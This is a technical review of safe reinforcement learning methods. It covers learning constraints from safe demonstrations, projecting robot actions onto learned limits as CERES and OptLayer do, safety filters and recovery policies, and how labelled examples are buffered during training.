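One part applies the KKT conditions to the expert's steps. It penalizes the network if the reward and the constraint are out of balance, if an expert's step gets a positive score, or if $\lambda \hat c$ is far from zero. Another term keeps the scores of the expert's steps close to zero, so that the network does not place the limit far beyond anything the expert did. The exact conditions link each step to the next, but training on them produced infinite or undefined losses in two environments and ruined the reward in the others. The method therefore applies a simplified version to each step separately.

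The other part supplies the unsafe examples. The program takes a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration and adds random noise to the actions to make 64 altered versions. It predicts where each version would lead with the learned dynamics, and scores the result as

$$\hat J = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h r(s_h, a_h) + \gamma^H \hat V(s_H),$$

where $H$ is 24 and $\hat V$ is an estimate of the reward still to come after the last step. Without $\hat V$, a rollout could look good merely because it sprints for 24 steps and then falls over. The program scores the expert's own actions in the same way, from the same starting state and with the same learned dynamics. It keeps only the altered rollouts that score higher.

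Zhang and colleagues prove a lemma to justify this rule. Suppose that the expert's trajectory is the best of all safe trajectories, that the dynamics are exact, and that $\hat V$ is the true value. The true value is the most reward that a safe policy can still earn from the last state, or minus infinity if no safe continuation exists. Then any rollout that beats the expert's must break the constraint somewhere in its $H$ steps. Such a rollout must have a safe continuation, since otherwise it would score minus infinity. If its $H$ steps were also safe, following them and then the best safe continuation would give a safe trajectory that earns more than the expert's, contradicting the assumption that the expert's is the best.

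The lemma again condemns a rollout without identifying the unsafe step. Instead of isolating single states as Chou and colleagues did, training pushes the average score over the rollout above a margin $m$ by minimizing

$$\max\Big(0,\; m - \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \hat c(s_h,a_h)\Big)^2.$$

Averaging the step scores in a rollout makes training easier than using a rule that requires only one step to be unsafe, but it also raises the scores of harmless steps in the same rollout.

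### How well the premises hold

The researchers acknowledge that none of the lemma's three premises holds exactly in practice. If a driver keeps to 0.4 where the limit is 0.5, the method labels speeding up to 0.45 unsafe, although it is safe and more rewarding. Counterfactual KKT has no equivalent of the 10% margin above to allow for this. Even the demonstrations in its maze tests were not quite optimal. A planner found a path on a grid and a simple controller followed it, whereas the reward depended on effort and on the distance to the target at every step.

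The dynamics model is a bigger concern, because it trains only on the expert's transitions and the altered rollouts soon diverge from them. In the robot tasks, actions range from −1 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. If the expert's action is 0, about 62% of the altered values end up at −1 or 1. The model has little or no data on what such actions do. Since the program keeps the rollouts that score best, it will also tend to keep those in which the model's errors exaggerate the reward.

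The value estimate is fitted to the expert's returns and never to a state with no safe continuation, so it cannot output minus infinity. A rollout that is safe for 24 steps but ends in an unavoidable crash may therefore pass the test. Its last steps should be labelled unsafe, though its early steps may be safe.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much these problems matter by comparing the kept rollouts with the true constraint in five simulated robot tasks. In three tasks every kept rollout contained a violation, and in the other two 92% and 95% did. Between 75% and 100% of the individual states were unsafe. The learned model predicted these states, so the figures don't establish that the same actions would have led to a violation in the simulator. That matters less for training, because a state beyond the limit is a correct unsafe example even if the model is wrong about how to reach it.

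The tasks also suit the method. Two of them limit forward speed, which the reward directly encourages, so a rollout with a higher reward usually breaks the limit. The half-cheetah's position limit is harder because the robot needs time to reach it. None of the kept rollouts broke it on the first step, but 83% were beyond it on the last.

### Results in mazes and on simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues compared their method, Counterfactual KKT, with ICSDICE and SMODICE in four mazes with obstacles of different shapes. SMODICE is an imitation method, which they adapted to map unsafe states. Counterfactual KKT received about 30,000 safe transitions, and the other two methods received a further 7,000 that could include violations. They measured overlap, which is the area both actually unsafe and marked unsafe, divided by the area that is either. The average overlap was 0.707 for Counterfactual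 KKT, 0.425 for ICSDICE and 0.379 for SMODICE.

To compare the three methods on a common scale, the researchers marked as unsafe every point that scored above the 85th percentile. Each method therefore marks about 15% of the map, however much of it is actually unsafe. The overlap measures whether a method gives unsafe places the highest scores, but not how well its own cut-off works. If the true unsafe region also covers 15% of the map, an overlap of 0.707 means that about 83% of the marked points are unsafe, compared with about 60% for an overlap of 0.425.

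A planner entered the unsafe regions on 4% to 9% of steps when it used maps learned by Counterfactual KKT, and on 14% to 21% when it used maps learned by ICSDICE. Even with the true map, it entered them on up to 6% of steps because the controller cut corners on the planned path.

On the five robot tasks, violations per 1,000-step episode fell by 34.6% to 96.8% relative to ICSDICE. The table gives averages over ten runs.

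| Robot and limit | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 96.8% |
| Ant, joint speed | 82.3 | 15.3 | 81.4% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 84.1% |
| Half-cheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 34.6% |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 56.3% |

The half-cheetah difference could be due to chance, since the runs had standard deviations of 59 and 49. Improving safety reduced reward by about 10% for the ant with the forward speed limit, while average reward rose slightly for the other ant and the hopper.

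Zhang and colleagues avoided unsafe data only when learning the constraint. To train the robots' policies, they used the same mixed dataset as ICSDICE, in which 23% to 74% of transitions break the limit, and removed the transitions that the network marked as unsafe. These experiments therefore don't demonstrate a complete training process starting from safe demonstrations alone.

Fewer violations are also weak evidence of a more accurate constraint. The researchers measured how often the network scores an unsafe state above a safe one, where guessing would give 50%. The half-cheetah's network did so 99% of the time, yet that task had the smallest reduction in violations. The networks for the hopper and the ant with limited joint speed did so only 60% and 62% of the time, yet violations fell by more than 80%. Strictness may partly explain this, because a strict filter can reduce violations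 simply by leaving the policy few risky examples to copy. The hopper's network allowed 24% of the mixed dataset, although 45% was safe.

Both parts of the loss were necessary. With the computed rollouts alone, the network ranked states slightly better on average but classified every transition in the mixed dataset as forbidden, and the robots received very little reward. With the KKT part alone, the network was too permissive in four of the five tasks.

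### A readable boundary around the demonstrations

*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) describes a method that uses no unsafe examples. The method draws boxes around the demonstrated data and forbids everything outside them. The designer first chooses some features, such as speed and distance to the nearest car. The algorithm looks for a feature along which the data fall into separate clusters, splits the data into one interval per cluster, and repeats this within each interval. The result is a decision tree that a program can rewrite as a list of rules.

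In a small navigation example, the expert walks right along the bottom of a square and then up the right-hand side, around an obstacle. The tree contains two boxes, one with $x$ from 0.1 to 0.7 and $y$ from 0.1 to 0.3, the other with $x$ from 0.7 to 0.9 and $y$ from 0.1 to 0.9. Together they form the L-shaped region that the agent needs to get round the obstacle. This region is not convex, although Baert and colleagues state that a union of boxes is. The points (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8) are both allowed, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), is not. The mistake doesn't affect the method, which checks each step against the rules and doesn't need convexity.

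Many of the rules only forbid places the expert had no reason to visit. To remove these rules, Baert and colleagues train an agent under the full set and discard any rule it hardly ever breaks, reasoning that breaking it offers no reward. In the example, this leaves one rule, which forbids $y$ above 0.3 where $x$ is between 0.1 and 0.7. Although learning the boxes requires no reward or simulator, pruning them requires both, as well as an agent that sometimes breaks the rules.

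Readable rules let a person notice bad ones. From recordings of German motorways, the method learned sensible minimum distances to other cars and the road's edge. It also learned a minimum speed of 20.67 metres per second, or about 74 km/h, which would forbid slowing down for a traffic jam. Baert and colleagues themselves question another rule, which makes the car prefer the left and middle lanes.

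Boxes around one task's data can be far too small for another task. In Safety Gym, a new agent using rules learned from a robot reaching a goal earned a reward of 13.9 on the same task, with a safety cost of 27.9. When the rules came from the same robot pushing a box, the safety cost fell to 4.5, but the reward fell to 0.5.

### What each method assumes

| Method | Reward | Dynamics | Form of the constraint | Data |
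|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues | Known | Known | Grid of cells | Safe, near-optimal |
| Counterfactual KKT | Known and differentiable | Learned from the demonstrations | Neural network | Safe, optimal |
| ICSDICE | Recorded in the data | Not needed | Learned cost on state-action pairs | Expert data plus possibly unsafe data |
| One-class trees | Needed only for pruning | Simulator needed only for pruning | Boxes in chosen features | Safe |

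All these methods except the trees rely on an accurate reward. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing the known reward in Counterfactual KKT with a network trained to predict it. Violations by the ant with limited joint speed rose from 15 to 89 per episode. They fell to 67 when the researchers also trained the network to match the slopes of the true reward, but calculating those slopes requires the true reward's formula, which the network was meant to replace.

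## Restricting exploration with a learned constraint

A training program can use a constraint model in four main ways. It can replace a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one (action projection), reject the action and sample another, hand control to a recovery policy, or execute the action and reduce the reward. CERES uses action projection.

### Projecting an action onto the limits

CERES takes its projection from an earlier method by three of the same researchers. Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, placed an optimization step between a policy network and a robot. The network proposes an action $\tilde{x}$, and the robot executes the solution of

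$$x^* = \arg\min_{x} \lVert x - \tilde{x} \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad Gx \le h.$$

This is a quadratic program because it minimizes the squared distance from the proposal under linear limits. The solution is the nearest action that meets every limit. A proposal that already meets them all stays as it is.

If the limits are $x_1 \le 0.03$ and $x_2 \le 0.05$, the projection changes a proposal of (0.08, 0.02) to (0.03, 0.02), because the horizontal component is 0.05 too large and the vertical one is within its limit. These limits run along the axes, so the program could clip each component separately. A slanted limit changes both components. If the only limit is $0.707x_1 + 0.707x_2 \le 0.05$, the same proposal lies about 0.021 beyond the boundary, and the projection moves it back by that distance, perpendicular to the boundary, to about (0.065, 0.005).

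That shortcut does not work with several slanted limits, so a solver has to work out which ones matter. OptLayer's solver typically needed about five iterations, and the whole step added 4 milliseconds to a 60-millisecond cycle.

Pham and colleagues tested OptLayer on an industrial arm with six joints that had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. The arm never collided in 7,000 simulated training episodes, and a real arm trained for six hours beside a cake without touching it. OptLayer's limits came from the robot's specifications and measured distances. CERES applies OptLayer's projection to limits that a network has learned, so the network's errors, whether missed hazards or false alarms, affect the robot's movements.

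### One step of CERES

Suppose the agent in the maze is close to a wall on its right. The policy network outputs a bell curve, and the agent draws the step (0.08, 0.02) from it. The constraint network takes the same state as input and outputs the two limits above. The solver returns (0.03, 0.02), the environment executes that step, and the agent receives a reward and a new state.

CERES then makes two records. The one for training the task policy contains the proposed step, (0.08, 0.02), and the reward. The one for training the constraint network contains the executed step, (0.03, 0.02), and whether and how the episode ended.

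CERES trains the constraint network on the executed step because the agent survived that step. If CERES stored the proposed step instead, the network would learn that stepping into the wall is safe.

The task policy needs the proposed step because PPO is an on-policy algorithm. It compares each action's probability under the updated policy with its probability under the policy that drew it, and the corrected action did not come from that policy. Suppose the bell curve is centred on the proposal with a standard deviation of 0.01. The corrected step is then five standard deviations from the centre. Shifting the centre towards it by a tenth of a standard deviation raises its probability density by 64%, compared with 10% for an action one standard deviation away. PPO usually limits such changes to 20%, so the corrected step would exceed the limit after a negligible change in the policy.

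The OptLayer experiments had already shown the problem in 2017 with TRPO, an older on-policy algorithm. Pham and colleagues trained the simulated arm in four ways and counted the episodes each took to reach an average reward of 700.

| Executed action | Action the policy learned from | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Proposed | 5,350 |
| Corrected | Proposed | 4,950 |
| Corrected | Corrected | Not reached |
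| Corrected | Both | 3,250 |

The version that learned from both proposed and corrected actions made two updates. The update on proposed actions reduced the reward by the amount each action broke the limits, while the update on corrected actions used the full reward. CERES uses the simpler method in the second row, which does not reduce the reward.

Projection also restricts what the constraint network can learn from new experience. Every corrected action lies exactly on the boundary of the allowed set, where the CERES loss is zero for both positive and negative examples. So a safe step there doesn't loosen the limits, and an agent can hit a wall at a misplaced limit without the loss moving that limit, at least until other examples shift it.

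### When many proposals have the same result

Under the limits above, proposals of (0.04, 0.02), (0.08, 0.02) and (0.10, 0.02) all become (0.03, 0.02) and earn the same reward. Every proposal that breaks both limits becomes (0.03, 0.05), the corner where they meet. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. Because the rewards are the same, training does not favor a proposal just beyond the limit over one far beyond it.

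The policy may even get more reward if its mean step is beyond the limit. Suppose the target is far to the right, so longer steps in that direction earn more reward, and the policy's steps again have a standard deviation of 0.01. If the mean step is exactly at the limit of 0.03, half of the sampled steps fall short of the limit and the average executed step is 0.026. If the mean step is 0.05, almost every sampled step exceeds the limit and is shortened by the projection, so the average executed step is 0.0299. The policy gets slightly more reward with the larger mean step, but would hit the wall without the projection.

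Aliasing can also reduce the reward when the best action is well inside the limits. Suppose the agent should step 0.01 to the right but currently aims for 0.08. Only about 3 draws in 10 million fall below 0.03, so the agent almost never gets evidence that a shorter step is better. Markgraf and colleagues demonstrate this with a four-propeller drone. They trained a network to predict the return of each proposed action in one state, then adjusted the action 50 times to raise the prediction. Without projection, the action reached the best one, which was in the safe set. With projection, the predictions were flat outside the safe set, and the action never got inside.

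Differentiating through the projection doesn't provide the missing signal about the limits either. When the proposed action breaks $x_1 \le 0.03$, the corrected action is $(0.03, \tilde{x}_2)$ whatever the value of $\tilde{x}_1$, so its derivative with respect to $\tilde{x}_1$ is zero.

Markgraf and colleagues compared the two arrangements on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy system. With TD3, whose policy always gives the same action in the same state, treating the projection as part of the environment often worked better, and some runs that differentiated through the projection failed to converge. With A2C, whose policy is random, the two arrangements are mathematically identical. CERES also has a random policy and treats the projection as part of the environment, but the proofs do not cover PPO.

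### Giving the policy a reason to respect the limits

The usual repair is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction,

$$w \lVert \tilde{x} - x^* \rVert^2,$$

where $w$ is a weight. A proposal of (0.08, 0.02) now costs $0.0025w$ and a proposal of (0.04, 0.02) only $0.0001w$, so the policy can tell them apart. OptLayer's reduced reward in the version that learned from both actions worked in a similar way.

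The penalty again requires tuning a weight, but a badly chosen weight no longer lets the agent through the wall. In the 2025 tests, the penalty clearly improved A2C's performance on the pendulum and quadrotor tasks and slightly improved it on the energy system task. It slightly reduced the return in the navigation task, where the shortest path runs close to obstacles. These results use the best of four weights for each task. With TD3, large weights made performance on the pendulum much worse.

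Markgraf and colleagues tested two other repairs for policies trained by differentiating through the projection. One adds the squared correction directly to the policy's loss at each step. This can bring a proposed action to the boundary but not inside it, because the added loss is zero both at the boundary and inside it. The other trains a second network, the penalty critic, to predict the total of future corrections, so the policy can also learn to avoid states where it will need correcting later. The penalty critic did better on the balancing and energy tasks, where good actions tend to be well inside the limits, and the simpler loss did better in navigation. With the better repair for each task, these policies matched or beat the penalized alternative but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

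All of these tests used safe sets that the researchers had calculated. If the constraint is learned instead, a correction penalty also applies when the agent proposes safe actions that the model wrongly forbids. The policy then stops proposing those actions, which makes these errors even harder to discover.

### Whether the projection can come off

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) concludes that a policy trained behind a safety filter, a mechanism that overrides unsafe actions, eventually performs as well as one trained with the constraints in mind. This is compatible with the evidence on aliasing, because aliasing makes the best policy harder to find but doesn't make it worse. However, the conclusion applies to the combined performance of the policy and the filter.

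*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) states that the policy alone does not inherit the filter's guarantee, so the filter has to stay on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy learns to avoid triggering unnecessary overrides. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) also aims for good performance with the filter still running.

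Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, try to make the filter unnecessary after training. They use a barrier function, a hand-written score $b$ that is zero or more in safe states. Their filter prevents the score from falling too quickly, with a rule of the form

$$b(\text{next state}) \ge \rho\, b(\text{current state}).$$

If $b$ is the distance to an obstacle and $\rho$ is 0.9, a robot 0.5 metres away may move no closer than 0.45 metres in the next step. During training, the filter corrects the robot's actions, and an extra reward term encourages it to propose actions that need no correction. Yang and colleagues report that a humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter. This is evidence that a policy can learn the limits, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy will respect them in a new situation.

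In some of the CERES experiments, the task policy could not have learned the limits. Pham and colleagues gave it only the agent's position and motion and the target's position, while the constraint network also received the distances to obstacles. The holes moved in every episode, so the policy could not infer their locations from its inputs. This split lets the policy specialize in reaching the target, but the constraint network then has to stay in place permanently.

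A policy performs better with a safety filter if it has also trained with that filter. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated car that earns reward for circling within boundaries. The filter is a second network that corrects the policy's actions, and the policy normally trains with those corrections in effect. When the policy skipped this training but still ran with the filter, the average return fell from 19.2 to 9.0 and the share of episodes without a violation fell from 100% to 98.4%. A new policy trained with the finished filter nearly matched the original, with a return of 18.5 and no violations. These are averages over three training runs.

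### Switching the constraint on gradually

At the start of training, CERES has few labelled examples and its limits can be badly wrong. Pham and colleagues therefore correct each proposed action only with a certain probability, and otherwise execute it unchanged. They found that a suitable probability is the network's current accuracy, which is the share of labelled actions that its limits classify correctly. If the network classifies 60% of the examples correctly, CERES corrects each proposed action with a probability of 60%.

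A poor model can slow the agent down, and in an environment with momentum, its false alarms can also cause violations that the unconstrained policy would have avoided. Suppose a force-controlled agent is moving towards a wall and proposes to brake at full strength, but the network wrongly limits braking to a tenth of that. The projection weakens the braking, and the agent hits the wall.

Unprojected steps also give the constraint network training examples that projection would prevent. If an agent takes a forbidden step and survives, that step becomes a positive example outside the limits, and training needs such examples to loosen them. An unconstrained recovery policy can also supply them.

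The drawback is that the constraint is applied at every step only if the network classifies every example correctly. At 99% accuracy, an agent that takes 100 steps has a 63% chance of at least one unprojected step. Most such steps are harmless if the policy has learned to propose safe actions, but it may not have learned this because of aliasing. At the same accuracy, an agent that tries to move into a wall on 20 steps of an episode, relying on the projection each time, has an 18% chance of hitting it.

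Accuracy is also an unreliable measure of whether the limits are ready. In the earlier example, where 950 of 1,000 labelled actions are safe, a network that allows everything scores 95%. CERES would then apply its limits to 95% of proposals and correct none of them. Calculating accuracy separately for safe and unsafe examples, then averaging the two, would give this network 50%. Neither figure measures how well the limits work in states unlike those in the stored examples.

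FAITH also introduces its corrections gradually, by a different method. Its filter network begins by leaving actions almost unchanged, and trains to minimize

$$\lVert x - \tilde{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \max\big(0,\; Q(s,x) + m\big),$$

where $x$ is the corrected action, $Q$ predicts the worst harm that will follow even if the agent then acts as safely as possible, and $m$ is a safety margin. A positive $Q$ means that a violation will occur. Training raises the weight $\lambda$, so the filter puts more and more emphasis on safety over staying close to the proposal.

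The final weight has to be large enough to keep the agent safe. In a simple task where the agent controls its acceleration along a line, almost no episodes were safe at a quarter of the normal maximum weight, because the reward was highest outside the safe region. Half of the maximum gave 99.99% safe episodes, and the full weight gave 100%. For the car, a quarter of the maximum still gave 95%. Zhang and colleagues measured the safety of FAITH's finished controller, so these figures don't show how many violations the gradual start caused during training.

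In a simulator, early crashes do little harm, so it makes sense to introduce the constraint gradually. On real equipment, even the first unprojected action could break the robot, so it is safer to train the constraint network on demonstrations beforehand and apply it to every action. A person then collects the additional safe examples needed to loosen limits that are too strict.

### A correction without a solver

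Dalal and colleagues' safety layer, from 2018, also projects actions onto linear limits, but it calculates the correction with a formula. For a signal with current value $\bar{c}$, limit $C$ and predicted response $g$ to the action, the corrected action is

$$x^* = \tilde{x} - \max\left(0,\; \frac{g \cdot \tilde{x} + \bar{c} - C}{g \cdot g}\right) g.$$

In the server room described earlier, the temperature is 24°C, the limit is 27°C and each unit of load adds 2°C. A proposal of 2 units would raise the temperature to 28°C, 1°C over the limit. The fraction is $1/4$, so the formula subtracts $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$ from the proposal, leaving 1.5 units.

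This is fast and simple, but it assumes that only one limit matters at a time. If several signals need a correction, the layer applies only the largest. With the limits $x_1 \le 0.03$ and $x_2 \le 0.05$, a proposal of (0.08, 0.09) would become (0.03, 0.09), which still breaks the limit on $x_2$. The method suits tasks where a reliable measurement exists and hazards rarely occur together, such as keeping a temperature below a single limit. In the corner of a maze, where both limits can apply at once, the full quadratic program is necessary.

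### Drawing another action

If the constraint model is a general classifier, the set of actions it allows may have gaps, and a forbidden action may have no unique nearest allowed action. The program can then keep drawing actions from the policy until the model accepts one. This method works for the narrow post described earlier.

Two methods from 2020 restrict exploration with a safety critic, a network that estimates the probability of eventual failure after each action. Safety Q-functions for RL trains the critic in a preliminary phase where failures are acceptable, then rejects actions above a risk threshold while the agent learns a new task. Conservative Safety Critics trains the critic to overestimate risk, so that it assigns high risk to actions with little evidence behind them. This should reduce missed hazards but increase false alarms.

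Rejection takes little compute only while the policy often proposes acceptable actions. If the constraint accepts 20% of draws, the program needs five on average to find an acceptable action. If it accepts 1%, there is a 37% chance that a hundred draws will all be rejected. Rejected actions are never executed, so the reward doesn't discourage the policy from proposing them unless the designer adds a penalty.

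In the recent FAITH experiments, Zhang and colleagues replaced the filter network with a related search that sampled 1,025 actions and chose the acceptable one closest to the proposed action. The search performed about as well as the network on the acceleration task, but on the car task safe episodes fell from 100% to 96.9%. It was 18 times slower on both tasks. The car has few controls, and this kind of search becomes harder as the number of controls grows. FAITH's network also controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints.

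### Handing over control

A recovery policy is useful when a small correction is no longer enough. A car heading for a wall may need several seconds of hard braking, and choosing the nearest allowed action at each step does not plan for that. Before the task begins, Recovery RL (2021) trains a safety critic on an offline set of recorded violations. During the task, a recovery policy takes over whenever the critic rates the proposed action as too risky. The task policy's record still contains the action it proposed, as in CERES.

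The offline set lets the agent learn to recognize danger without causing every accident itself, but someone must already have recorded the violations. This approach suits a robot with a history of failures, or one whose failures an engineer can stage cheaply. CERES trains a recovery policy too, but uses it only to label actions, so it never takes over from the task policy.

Handing control to the recovery policy also produces a strong form of aliasing. If that policy chooses the same action after every risky proposal in a given state, all of those proposals receive the same reward, however different they were. A recovery policy that is good at avoiding failure may also be useless for the task, so a critic that overestimates risk can keep interrupting the agent without helping it reach its target.

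In *Turning Safety into Competence*, the filter takes a fixed number of gradient-descent steps to search for an action that is close to the agent's proposal and that its critic rates as safe. Staying close to the proposal keeps the disruption small when the search succeeds. If the search fails, the fallback policy acts instead.

### Learning a penalty instead

Intrinsic fear, proposed in 2016, lets the agent execute its chosen action. It trains a classifier to predict whether a catastrophe is likely within a set number of steps, and lowers the agent's estimate of future reward in proportion to the predicted danger. The penalty therefore begins before a catastrophe happens.

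With a learned penalty, no aliasing occurs, because every action has its own consequences, and the finished policy needs no filter. Wrongly penalizing a safe action is also less harmful than blocking it, since the agent can still try the action if the reward is high enough. But the agent can still take an unsafe action that is correctly penalized, so the penalty is suitable for simulators and for hazards that the agent may occasionally touch, but not for protecting equipment during training.

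The agent's behavior also depends on the size of the penalty. In 2017, Pham and colleagues varied a fixed collision penalty for a simulated two-joint arm before they introduced OptLayer. With a penalty of 20, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle and sometimes hit it to start a new episode. With 1,000, it stayed near its starting position and ignored the targets. Penalties of 100 and 200 gave similar rewards, but 200 halved the number of collisions. A learned penalty gives earlier warnings than this fixed one, but the designer still has to choose its weight.

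### Freezing and getting stuck at a boundary

An agent under an overly cautious constraint often seems to freeze. In CERES, the tightest limits lie 0.01 from the interior point. If both limits are that tight and the interior point is zero, the agent can move at most 0.01 up and 0.01 to the right per step. Reaching a target one unit up and one unit to the right then takes 100 steps, which is the whole episode, compared with 15 steps at full speed.

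A learned constraint may be too strict if crashes fall, timeouts rise and the executed steps are much shorter than the proposed ones. These signs can also appear when the caution is justified. In a simulator, a researcher can check by restarting from the same states with the constraint off. If the agent then reaches the target safely, the constraint was limiting it unnecessarily.

An agent can also get stuck against a correct limit. Suppose a wide wall separates it from the target and the policy always proposes a step straight towards the target. The projection removes the part of the step that points into the wall, so the agent slides along the wall until it is level with the target, where the remaining part of the step is zero and it stops. Randomness moves it slightly along the wall, but the next steps bring it back. In a log, this appears as constant corrections in the same direction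 while the agent's position hardly changes.

This happens because the projection considers only the distance between two actions at one moment, not what happens later. A policy trained with the projection can learn to go around the wall, because proposed actions that differ in their movement along the wall lead to different results. A policy trained without it may perform poorly once the projection pushes it off its usual route.

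*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) reports that a barrier-function filter often pushed robots that had learned their tasks from demonstrations into unfamiliar states, from which they struggled to recover. A filter that instead slowed the robot down along its planned path achieved a 51% higher task success rate. Slowing down suits a robot arm near a person, but it would not help an agent that has to move out of the way.

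### When no action is safe

The projection has no solution if the limits exclude every action. The interior point in CERES prevents this, so the only sign that no safe action existed is a crash in which every executed action met the limits. The same kind of crash occurs when the network misses a hazard, so a researcher has to test afterwards whether any action could have prevented it.

FAITH instead looks for the least harmful action. If every action has a positive predicted harm, the second term of its loss can't reach zero, and a large $\lambda$ makes the filter reduce the harm as far as it can. Zhang and colleagues show that an ideal filter comes within

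$$\frac{D^2}{\lambda}$$

of the lowest predicted harm, where $D$ is the greatest distance between any two available actions. In a square of actions from −0.1 to 0.1 in each direction, $D^2$ is 0.08, so with $\lambda = 100$ the difference is at most 0.0008. The bound applies to the predicted harm, which may itself be wrong.

They tested this by pushing a simulated humanoid near a region that represented a person. Entering the region counted as unsafe, but falling over did not. FAITH kept the robot out of the region in 85.5% of episodes, compared with 84.5% for the best version of a barrier-function filter. In episodes where every method failed, the robot's deepest entry into the region averaged 0.153 with FAITH and at least 0.165 with the alternatives. These differences are small, and the results varied widely between episodes. FAITH also earned about 30% less reward, because the robot let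 itself fall away from the person when it could not stay upright safely.

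## Storing examples and sharing constraints across parallel workers

CERES keeps training its constraint network while the agent explores, so it has to store labelled examples between updates. The examples it keeps, and how long it keeps them, determine which hazards the network still detects late in training.

### What CERES stores

CERES keeps three separate stores. The first holds the task policy's trajectories, which contain its states, proposed actions and rewards. CERES uses each batch for one policy update and then discards it. The second is the constraint buffer, which holds labelled state-action pairs from both the task and recovery policies. CERES reuses these pairs for as long as they stay in the buffer. The third holds the uncertain states from which recovery episodes start.

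In each iteration of Pham and colleagues' pseudocode, CERES runs and updates the task policy, then the recovery policy. It then adds the new labelled pairs to the constraint buffer, trains the constraint network, and passes the task policy's new uncertain states to the recovery environment. The recovery policy therefore works on states from earlier iterations, and an uncertain pair gets its label at least one iteration late.

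The delay can grow if crashes require more recovery episodes per iteration than the recovery environment runs. With a look-ahead of six steps, each crash leaves six uncertain pairs, and finding where the labels change takes up to three tests. If each test allows five attempts, 100 crashes can require 1,500 recovery episodes. Running fewer than that per iteration creates a backlog of the pairs closest to danger.

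The constraint buffer starts empty, and the pseudocode only adds to it. Pham and colleagues give no maximum size and no rule for deleting old examples. Neither appears in the README of their published code repository, so a reader would have to check the source files to find out whether the released code limits the buffer. The repository contains three commits and two worked examples, the fixed maze and the random obstacles. It builds on OpenAI Baselines, a library of reinforcement learning algorithms, and according to the README, compatibility was last checked in September 2018. The repository is archived and read-only, so anyone updating the code has to work on a copy.

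Examples in these tasks take up little memory, so saving memory is not a strong reason to delete them. With random obstacles, the state consists of 14 numbers: two each for the agent's position, the target's position and the agent's velocity, and eight for distances to obstacles. The action adds two numbers and the label adds one, which makes 17 numbers per example, or 68 bytes at four bytes each. Ten million examples would take up 680 megabytes. If the state were instead a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels, ten million examples would take up about 70 gigabytes.

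### Balanced batches

For the fixed maze, Pham and colleagues built each training batch from 32 positive and 32 negative examples. One pass through all 15,994 negatives takes 500 batches, which also contain about 16,000 positives, so each of the 7,228 positives appears about 2.2 times on average.

They mention weighting the two parts of the loss as an alternative. A random batch of 64 from this dataset would contain about 44 negatives and 20 positives, and multiplying the loss on positives by 2.2 would restore the balance.

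Weighting works less well when one class is very rare. If one example in 1,000 is negative, about 94% of random batches of 64 contain no negatives. In the remaining batches, the negative example's loss would have to be multiplied by about 1,000. Most updates would therefore include no hazards, while a few would be very large and driven by a single crash. Balanced batches avoid these jumps because every update includes both classes.

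However, balanced batches can't add information that the buffer lacks. With 100 negatives and 99,900 positives, each negative appears about 1,000 times in one pass through the positives. A network can memorize 100 examples without learning what makes them dangerous. Labelling mistakes also matter more, because one safe action wrongly labelled negative influences training as much as 999 positives.

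### Why a working constraint runs out of unsafe examples

Early in training, the agent crashes often and fills the constraint buffer with negative examples. Once the constraint works, the agent takes mostly safe actions, so nearly all new examples are positive. Saunders and colleagues faced the same shortage of negative examples once their agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, because the human overseer rarely saw one to label.

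Suppose the buffer holds 100,000 pairs and deletes the oldest first. When the constraint starts working, 5,000 of them (5%) are negative. From then on, one new pair in 1,000 is negative. After 50,000 more pairs, half of the old negatives have been deleted and 50 new ones added, which leaves 2,550. After 100,000, the buffer holds only about 100 negatives.

The network can then lose limits it had learned correctly. Its weights affect its output in many states at once, so fitting the positives in one place can loosen the limits in another, and few negatives remain to prevent this. The agent starts crashing again, which refills the buffer, and the cycle can repeat. In a log, this would appear as occasional bursts of crashes long after the agent seemed to have learned the constraint.

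The recovery policy only partly makes up for the shortage. Many of its starting states come from the last few steps before a crash, so fewer crashes mean fewer risky starting states. Episodes that run out of time also produce uncertain pairs, but a slow agent is usually not in danger.

If CERES never deletes anything, as the pseudocode implies, it keeps its negatives, but most of them can come from early training, when the recovery policy was weakest and most likely to label a recoverable state as unrecoverable. Suppose 5% of the first million pairs are negative, and 0.1% of the next nine million. The buffer would then hold 50,000 early negatives and 9,000 later ones, so 85% of the negatives would date from the first tenth of training.

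### Keeping hazards without keeping old mistakes

The simplest remedy is to store positives and negatives separately, each with its own limit. A store for 50,000 negatives that receives one per 1,000 pairs takes 50 million pairs to fill, so early crashes stay available throughout most training runs. Positives can be replaced much faster because the agent constantly produces more. Separate stores solve the shortage of negatives but don't fix outdated labels, and may keep them around longer.

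Another remedy is to protect demonstrations from deletion. A person's recorded actions don't become less safe as training continues, and they may cover places the agent no longer visits. But protection would also preserve mislabelled examples, such as the thousands of reversed steps in the fixed maze that Pham and colleagues labelled as negative even though they were safe. It is better to protect only the person's own actions and let the program replace examples it generated by a shortcut such as reversing steps.

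A program can correct outdated labels by retesting them, but it has to record how each label arose. In a deterministic environment, labels from observed crashes stay negative and labels from successful recoveries stay positive, provided the look-ahead is long enough. Only negative labels from failed recovery attempts need retesting. If the improved recovery policy now recovers, the program changes that label and the labels of all earlier pairs in the trajectory to positive.

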